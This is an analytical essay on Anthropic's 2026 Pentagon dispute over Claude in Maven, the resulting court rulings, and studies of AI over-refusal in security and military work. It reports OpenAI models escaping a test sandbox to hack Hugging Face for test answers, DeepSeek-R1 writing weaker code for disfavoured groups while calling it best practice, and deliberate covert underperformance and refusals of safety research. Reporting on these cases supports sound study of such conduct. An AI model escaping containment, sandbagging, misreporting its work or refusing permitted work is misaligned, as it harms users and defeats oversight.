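Besides marking objects in video, Palantir's version of Maven puts satellite images, drone footage, radar and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets, and helps officers match each one with a weapon. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Researchers at Georgetown University estimated that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

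Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Claude is a large language model, a program that can summarise reports and answer questions about them. The public doesn't know exactly what Claude did inside Maven. According to The Intercept, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military command responsible for the Middle East used Claude for "target identification", among other things, in the bombing of Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

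A cautious supplier gave the Pentagon less protection than one might expect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the best account of the arrangement and sets out the facts neither side disputed. Anthropic trained the model to behave well before handing it over. The government version, Claude Gov, gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the requests, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. The ban on two uses existed only in the contract, and Anthropic probably would not have known if an officer had broken it.

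### The two excluded uses

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic had already allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it gave up most of its restrictions. It refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human involvement.

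Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life, across the whole country. His objection was therefore to an AI that works well, and a promise to obey the law would not rule out the practice that worried him most.

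Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because, he wrote, current models "are simply not reliable enough" and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk, although he thought the weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Parnas had made a similar objection to missile defence, but he didn't expect research to help. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

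That offer matters a great deal to the worry that refusals make weapons less safe, because Anthropic was refusing a use while volunteering to do the software assurance that might make it acceptable. Anthropic is the only public source for the offer, and the public doesn't know what the company would have done, what it would have charged, or why the Pentagon didn't accept.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for either purpose and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. If so, the two limits should have barely restricted the military. Officials objected mainly to letting a company decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real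 time to get an exception. No commander would want to do that during an attack. "Mass surveillance" also has no agreed definition, so a company and a general could honestly disagree about whether an operation qualified.

Michael's second complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. But no one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

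On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier without disrupting its operations.

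Anthropic refused openly. It named the two uses it objected to, explained its reasons, and gave the Pentagon ample chance to look elsewhere. The refusal was also only partial, since the company wanted to go on doing everything else. The Pentagon turned it into a complete break. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work the same day. An employer may not let someone refuse one task and keep doing the useful ones.

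### A supplier's influence as a security risk

A supply chain risk is, roughly, the danger that somebody will tamper with a product before or after the military buys it. Congress passed the laws on such risks mainly to deal with sabotage, such as a foreign government hiding malicious code in a router. Hegseth formally applied the label to Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, one from 2010 and the other from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge the label in separate courts.

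The official case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic replied with evidence that the government didn't rebut. Once a model is running on a military system, the company can't reach it, change it or shut it down. It can only train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it for real work.

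On 27 August Judge Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law. She ruled that the law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a company's open argument about its contract. By then the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin decided that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for that criticism, which violated the company's right to free speech.

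The government had weakened its own case. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Anthropic's newer Mythos model to protect important software. The Pentagon's rules also required a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company.

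The appeals court in Washington, which handles cases under the 2018 law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's argument at length. The law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops doing what its owner needs. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, so the argument doesn't require a hidden switch. The Pentagon could avoid that influence by keeping an old version indefinitely, but the judges wrote that it can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

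These judges were worried about an influence that Anthropic exercised openly, whereas Pakistani officials had feared a secret kill switch in an American nuclear lock. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. But those refusals came from the model's training, and the two limits in the Pentagon's contract could not have switched anything off.

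The majority's reasoning also applies to every other company that trains AI for the military. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that even leaving aside the kill switch, the Pentagon would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that unpredictability isn't unique to Claude. Anthropic's influence isn't very dangerous if the Pentagon's tests can catch an unwelcome change in a new version. If they can't, the Pentagon has no good way to check the versions it gets from OpenAI, Google or xAI either.

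OpenAI may have more control over its model than Anthropic had, because it runs the safety software itself and can update it at any time. The majority could answer that OpenAI gave the Pentagon less reason to expect trouble, since it had agreed to let its model be used for all lawful purposes. That is a sensible consideration for a buyer, but the label still went to a company that may have had less technical control and was more candid about its limits.

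Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent. She thought the law was aimed at deception, not at "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contract, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the ruling gives suppliers a reason to hide their doubts. Lawfare reported that government lawyers had said they feared undisclosed guardrails, reflecting the company's own moral views, that might endanger troops and civilians. A company that built in such guardrails would be covertly underperforming, and the Pentagon would be right to remove it, but nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had done this. "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", Henderson said in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

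Others think Lin got it wrong. Writing for a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to use a law aimed at saboteurs. On the other side, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the uncertainty the September ruling creates for contractors.

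The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so the two rulings can stand together. The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

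### OpenAI, Google and xAI take over

Replacing Claude took months, which suggests that Anthropic was harder to replace than Google had been. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said that the change had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

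Michael had negotiated with Anthropic, written the memo against it and defended the switch, so he had a strong interest in calling it a success. He gave no figures for his account of what users thought. Even if he was right, users can prefer a model for reasons largely unrelated to safety. An officer under pressure may like one that answers in two seconds without caveats, and won't find out for weeks, if ever, that some of its answers were wrong.

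He argued more convincingly that relying on any single supplier is a mistake. With several models, the Pentagon can keep working if one company withdraws or falls behind, and analysts can compare their answers. Anthropic's removal may therefore have left the military less fragile in one respect, although two models given the same out-of-date report may well make the same mistake.

OpenAI has published part of its contract. The table compares it with the terms Anthropic had, using OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and Lin's ruling.

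| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | Systems the company can't reach | Cloud only, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
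| Can the company check how the military uses it? | No | OpenAI says yes |
| Published test of reliability in targeting | None | None |

On paper, OpenAI's deal is stronger than Anthropic's in some ways and weaker in others. Its clause on purchased data deals with the practice Amodei had complained about. OpenAI and the Pentagon added that clause within days of the original deal, after what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a widespread backlash. The quarrel with Anthropic had drawn attention to the subject, so Anthropic's refusal probably helped improve OpenAI's contract, though nobody can prove this. Officials could still argue about what counts as "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, for example when a search for foreigners also collects data on thousands of Americans.

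The clause on autonomous weapons depends heavily on the Pentagon's rules. It forbids the AI to direct a weapon by itself only where a law, regulation or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on such weapons doesn't ban them outright. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change, but the published text dates the directive without dating the laws, regulations or policies that require human control.

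OpenAI relies more on keeping its models in the cloud. A fully autonomous weapon has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, so it can't depend on a model in a data centre. This is an obstacle to putting ChatGPT inside a drone, but it does much less to prevent an officer from approving a list of targets generated in the cloud after barely glancing at each one.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI, but neither side has released the full text. Heidy Khlaaf, a former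 OpenAI safety engineer, thinks such a model would probably have few or no safeguards. The phrase could also describe a model that doesn't refuse to process an intelligence report because it contains the word "missile", as a consumer chatbot might. The document doesn't make clear which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

Much less is known about Google and xAI. The Intercept obtained contract papers for OpenAI's classified work that contain a section on "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

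All four companies had also promised in 2025 to forecast the risks of their own models and to rehearse possible failures with the military. When the Pentagon removed Anthropic, it lost one of its four sources of such warnings. Khlaaf doubts these forecasts are worth much, since a company has an obvious interest in playing down the dangers of its own product. She would prefer independent tests.

Nobody has published an independent test that compares Claude with its replacements in Maven. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before using it, comparing its answers on realistic tasks with people's, but it hasn't released the results. Its main weapons-testing office had lost much of its staff the year before. A fair test wouldn't be very difficult to design. Testers could give every model the same few hundred old target files, including some whose intelligence later proved wrong, and count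 how often each model approved a mistake or raised a doubt. Without such a test, the claim that the military's AI became less reliable when Anthropic left is a guess, and so is Michael's claim that the change went well.

The evidence about limits on use is better. The Pentagon got the wording it wanted, and in September Michael still wanted to use software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that he suggested the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. Anthropic's refusal kept the company out of two uses it thought wrong, but no one has shown that it kept the Pentagon from either use.

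### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Trump had issued his order the day before, and the Pentagon had barely begun to remove Claude. Maven, which reportedly still ran Claude, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

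The causes of the strike are disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in the strike.

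The strike is known to have killed the children, and Maven is widely reported to have been using Claude in the same campaign. It is only an inference that Claude handled this target, and a further inference that a better or more cautious model would have prevented the strike on the school. If a database still listed the building as a military site, any model that relied on the database might have suggested it. A good model might have flagged how old the entry was, but an officer would still have had to read the warning and act on it.

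Maven had not yet switched to OpenAI, Google and xAI when the strike happened, so the switch can't be blamed for it. The strike is also evidence that having a careful supplier isn't enough to prevent a disaster. Anthropic had trained the model and kept its two limits in the contract, but neither limit applied to a strike abroad that a person had approved. The company also couldn't see what officers asked Claude, so it had no chance to notice a mistake.

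Speed may matter more than the choice of model. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each target may get far longer than that, but the total number of mistakes still grows with the pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers without AI choose 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, or two a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets them choose 1,000 targets a day, they get ten wrong. This growth in use is g in the earlier formula, and it could outweigh any improvement that Anthropic's or OpenAI's engineers make to the model. The Intercept has also reported that Hegseth cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, the people most likely to ask whether a building had become a school.

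Anthropic could have helped most after the strike, by finding out whether Claude had missed something and training the next version to catch it. That would have required records the company wasn't allowed to see, and by then the Pentagon was replacing Claude. OpenAI says its staff and software will be able to check how the military uses its models. If that is true, OpenAI should be able to answer the question Amodei couldn't.

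## AI models that refuse, and models that do the work badly

Anthropic's two limits on military use existed only in a contract. AI models also refuse requests directly, either because a developer trained them to or because a separate filter checks each request and blocks some. Refusing a legitimate request is called an over-refusal. Over-refusals are a particular problem in network security, where defenders have to study the same attacks that intruders use. For example, a defender who finds a strange program on a server needs to know how it survives a restart, which is almost the same question that someone writing such a program would ask.

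### Student defenders

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests, all made by defenders, from an American contest in which student teams protect working networks from professional hackers. The researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and model tests to AI developers and so benefits if developers worry about a new kind of failure.

Together, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. They refused no requests to help read activity logs.

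Refusals seemed to depend heavily on wording. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team, more often (21.8%) than students who didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them too. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim is poor evidence, but making it shouldn't count against the student.

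These rates are probably too high. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases. When three of the researchers read 200 of the responses, they found refusals in 35%, while the program had found them in 50%. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a complete answer about hardening a firewall. That may be why the rate for hardening was so high.

The result on authorisation is also shaky, because only about one request in 17 claimed authorisation, and those requests may have been riskier in other ways. When the researchers rewrote refused requests to remove the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model's answers vary between attempts, so some of them might have succeeded on a second try without any change.

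The study also does not show that refusals left any network less secure. Its description of methods mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but the results do not include that comparison.

### Newer models

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models released since 2024, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 150 real questions from a security website. Three experts had sorted these into 50 harmless questions, 50 ambiguous ones and 50 requests for something dangerous.

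The models answered nearly all the harmless questions. They fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous ones, and gave partial help, refused or were blocked by a filter on the rest. When the researchers inserted two invented refusals earlier in the conversation, the share of ambiguous questions they fully answered fell to 57.8%. A defender who has been refused once may therefore keep getting refusals until they start a new conversation.

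The two studies used different questions, so comparing them can't show exactly how much models have improved, but newer models seem to have little trouble with plainly harmless requests. They have more trouble with requests on which even experts might disagree. In one request from Yang and colleagues' collection, a person wanted to test whether their own website could withstand password guessing from many places at once. The experts decided that a model should refuse, because the same answer would help someone attack another person's site.

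Defenders often need that kind of answer. The Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026) cites Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group, who says it is almost impossible to confirm that a fault is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. Some apparent faults turn out to be unreachable, and others look fixed until someone tries the attack again.

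A person who refuses to work on a system usually has a view about it and who will use it, but models' refusals often don't depend on either. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports that refusals depended almost entirely on how the user worded a request, and hardly at all on whether the target was something like a hospital or a power grid. A model that behaves this way can refuse to help a defender and still help someone attack a hospital.

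In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) found a similar problem outside security. They asked 18 versions of language models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though the requests posed no separate danger. They usually discussed what was wrong with the rule, but this often made no difference to whether they helped.

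### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an over-refusal caused problems during a real attack. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards removed. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. They were looking for answers to the test.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted an AI model to analyze them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their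 own computers, and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

This is good evidence that a refusal can hinder people who are protecting a system, but the damage seems to have been small. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither he nor Hugging Face says how long the delay was. The refusals were open, so staff knew at once that they needed another tool. They were also unusually well placed to find one because their business is running AI models, whereas hospital staff might have spent the night reading logs by hand.

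Hugging Face's business depends on downloadable models, so it gains when commercial ones look unreliable. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, questioned their reliability in an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle*. But the company wrote in its disclosure that the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Politicians have pressed developers both to tighten their safeguards and to loosen them. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's newest models, after reports that someone had bypassed their safeguards against hacking. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited the Hugging Face case as proof that American safeguards were too strict.

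A refusal can also leave a known security flaw unfixed. In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped the work. This is one angry person's account, and an engineer can write one line by hand. Being blocked would matter more to someone who relies on AI because they can't write the fix themselves.

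### Questions from soldiers

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 31 publicly available models would answer military questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask. The table shows a selection of the results as percentages. Most of the remaining responses were blank, probably because a filter had stopped them.

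| Model | Answered | Avoided the question | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 0.8 | 97.3 |

The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate can't be taken as its rate on a soldier's ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to the military and would like its customers to think that ordinary models are unsuitable. The company keeps its military test sets private, so outsiders can't easily judge how many of the questions a public model ought to answer. A soldier who has to protect a convoy has a legitimate reason to ask how terrorists attack one, but a model can't tell who is asking from the question alone.

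Military customers can use versions of AI models made for them, such as Claude Gov. Refusals lead some users to switch to models modified to refuse less.

FitzGerald and colleagues also used AI to generate a larger set of questions, some of which had no answer. One asked about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic equipment without naming a ship. Many models refused such questions on safety grounds when they could have said that they didn't know. A soldier who is refused may wrongly conclude that the information exists and look for a model that will provide it.

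### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

FitzGerald and colleagues measured how often models answered the veterans, but not how good the answers were. DeepSeek-R1, which answered the most, had done badly on a test of quality a few months earlier. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment by CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that tracks Chinese hackers. CrowdStrike tested whether this Chinese model wrote less secure code for customers whom the Chinese government dislikes.

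The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks on subjects such as databases and encryption. Before each task, they told the model who it was working for, using 121 descriptions, one of which was blank. A typical description was a bank in Taiwan. The customer did not affect what the code needed to do. The researchers ran every combination five times, making 30,250 requests, and had another AI model score each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the programs as a check, and the AI judge identified the vulnerable ones with 91% accuracy.

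DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no customer was named and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a 43% increase, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and a page for administrators. But the site never checked who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrators' page and read the members' details. The researchers repeated this several times and found severe faults every time. A similar site for a football fan club also had faults, but they were much milder.

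The same model also openly refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code got worse. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek's model to follow the government's line made it associate particular groups with bad things in general. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately taught the model to write bad code for these groups. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike's explanation is plausible, but the company didn't test it.

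In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Uren (2025) suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results. CrowdStrike published the exact rate for one very specific customer in Tibet but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet, and Uren assumes those rates were less dramatic.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The model wrote 250 programs for each description, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the blank description. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons, so three or four gaps of that size would probably turn up even if the customer made no difference. The overall pattern is more convincing, because chance is unlikely to produce large gaps for several of the subjects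 that the Chinese government is most sensitive about. CrowdStrike could settle the matter by publishing all 121 rates.

### Would a model write worse code for a weapon?

CrowdStrike's descriptions included governments, critical infrastructure and the Islamic State, but no arms maker or surveillance agency. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that has learned to avoid violence would write a worse tracker for the drone. But CrowdStrike warns that other models may have their own triggers.

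The same method would work for weapons. Researchers could give a model 50 programming tasks and tell it that the customer is a hospital, a bank, a missile manufacturer or a police surveillance unit. They should choose the comparisons in advance and publish all of them. The tasks should be identical for every customer, because code that steers a missile is harder to write than code that books an appointment.

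The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave four models the job of a programmer inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of AI safety research. It confirmed no cases. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research, citing reasons such as concern about helping to train models like themselves. Those refusals could slow down work meant to make AI safer, but the researchers at least knew which experiments still needed doing.

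### Why bad work is worse than a refusal

Suppose a company in Tibet orders 1,000 programs from a model. If the model refuses to write 450 of them, the company can hire someone else to write those. If the model writes all 1,000, about 272 will be vulnerable instead of 190, going by the rates CrowdStrike reported. The company won't know which ones are vulnerable and will have no reason to check more carefully than usual.

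A buyer who tests a model before relying on it may miss the problem, because the model will pass if the tests never mention Tibet. The model may also describe its own bad work as good. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software with severe security flaws and described it as following "PayPal's best practices". This is covert underperformance even if nobody intended it. The people who depend on the software are in the same position as the people on the bus when an engineer pretends to have repaired the tracker.

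An open refusal can also become covert underperformance before it reaches the user. Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps without a person watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a network might meet a refusal at one step, leave the system exposed and still report that it has finished. Designers can reduce this risk by making the agent list every step that it skipped or that a filter blocked.

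In 2026 Anthropic deliberately made its models covertly underperform on some requests. It stated in the documentation for its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models that it would identify requests aimed at building advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (Willison, 2026). A researcher could have spent weeks on an experiment without realising that the help was intentionally poor, and an AI safety researcher might have wrongly concluded that a useful method didn't work.

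Anthropic argued that the restriction would avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms. Secrecy helps because someone who can see a filter working can change the request until it gets through. But secrecy misleads every honest user whom the filter catches by mistake, and once the policy is public, any user who gets a poor answer may suspect sabotage.

After a few days of protest, Anthropic changed the policy. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), and warned that the company's filters might wrongly block more requests while it adjusted them. Under the new policy, users can see when a request goes to an older model (Fortune, 2026). The help may be no better than before, but a researcher who knows about the switch can use another company's model or discount the results.

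### What developers' rules say

The hidden restriction fit poorly with Anthropic's own rules. The company's published constitution for Claude allows the model to decline all or part of a task, sometimes without giving reasons. But Claude is supposed to make clear that it is declining, and it must not deliberately do weaker work while pretending to do its best.

Since 2025 OpenAI has also trained its models to give as much safe help as they can when part of a request is dangerous, instead of refusing the whole request. A model might explain how an attack works and how to block it, but leave out working code. Partial help suits a defender who mainly needs to understand the problem. But a user can mistake it for a complete answer, so the model should say what it has left out.

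These documents set out what developers want, but training doesn't always achieve it. Developers can also set the wrong limits and change them later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to block fewer requests by mistake, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology.

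### Checking who is asking

A model can't tell a defender from an attacker by reading a request, but its developer can check who holds the account. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, recommends that developers confirm a user's authorisation outside the conversation, because an attacker could falsely claim it in a message. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes.

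Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find their faults. They have to provide evidence of their work, and Anthropic's target of two weeks is slipping because of high demand.
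- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and aircraft controls. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage. Anthropic admits that approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work, such as turning a fault into a working attack, under different levels of access. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Approved users on the lower level, Blue, get the same model without the outside filters, but it completed only 2.0% because the model itself still refused. Users on the higher level, Red, get GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, and it completed 95.0%.

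OpenAI designed and ran this test, and it covers only the riskiest kind of work, so it doesn't show how well Blue access serves someone cleaning up after a break-in. But OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber has found more than 400 serious faults in a widely used operating system and a fault in Google's Chrome browser that Google has since fixed. A model that refused to build attacks would probably have missed some of these faults, or left the researchers unable to show that they mattered.

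Verified access gives the developer a lot of power over who can defend themselves properly. When choosing among applicants, OpenAI considers how much each could strengthen security more widely, according to one of its help pages. That is reasonable if access is scarce, but it favours well-known companies over a school's only technician. Applicants to Anthropic's scheme must prove their identity, sometimes with a live photograph, and in most cases let the company keep records of their work. The angry engineer refused to apply partly for those reasons.

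A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday can't wait even two days for approval, so it needs to apply in advance or have another model ready. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have another model ready.

Developers can also protect people who never apply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing free software that anyone can use. When a common program is repaired, the school's technician can get the repair without a passport check.

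### Do refusals stop attackers?

Bianco, who works for Cisco, argues that refusals mostly burden defenders. Attackers can download a capable model with few restrictions, while many security teams depend on commercial models that refuse their requests. He thinks this was worth tolerating while the commercial models were far ahead, but that downloadable ones have closed most of the gap. Cisco sells security products, but its interests here are much the same as its customers'.

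Attackers have tried to use refusals to protect malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (Markovic, 2026) reports an attempt to trigger a model's safeguards so that it would stop analysing a malicious program.

But many attackers still use commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking and surveillance. Anthropic would have found little if every serious attacker had moved to unrestricted models. However, the company chose which cases to publish and has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The report also can't include attackers who switched to other models and succeeded.

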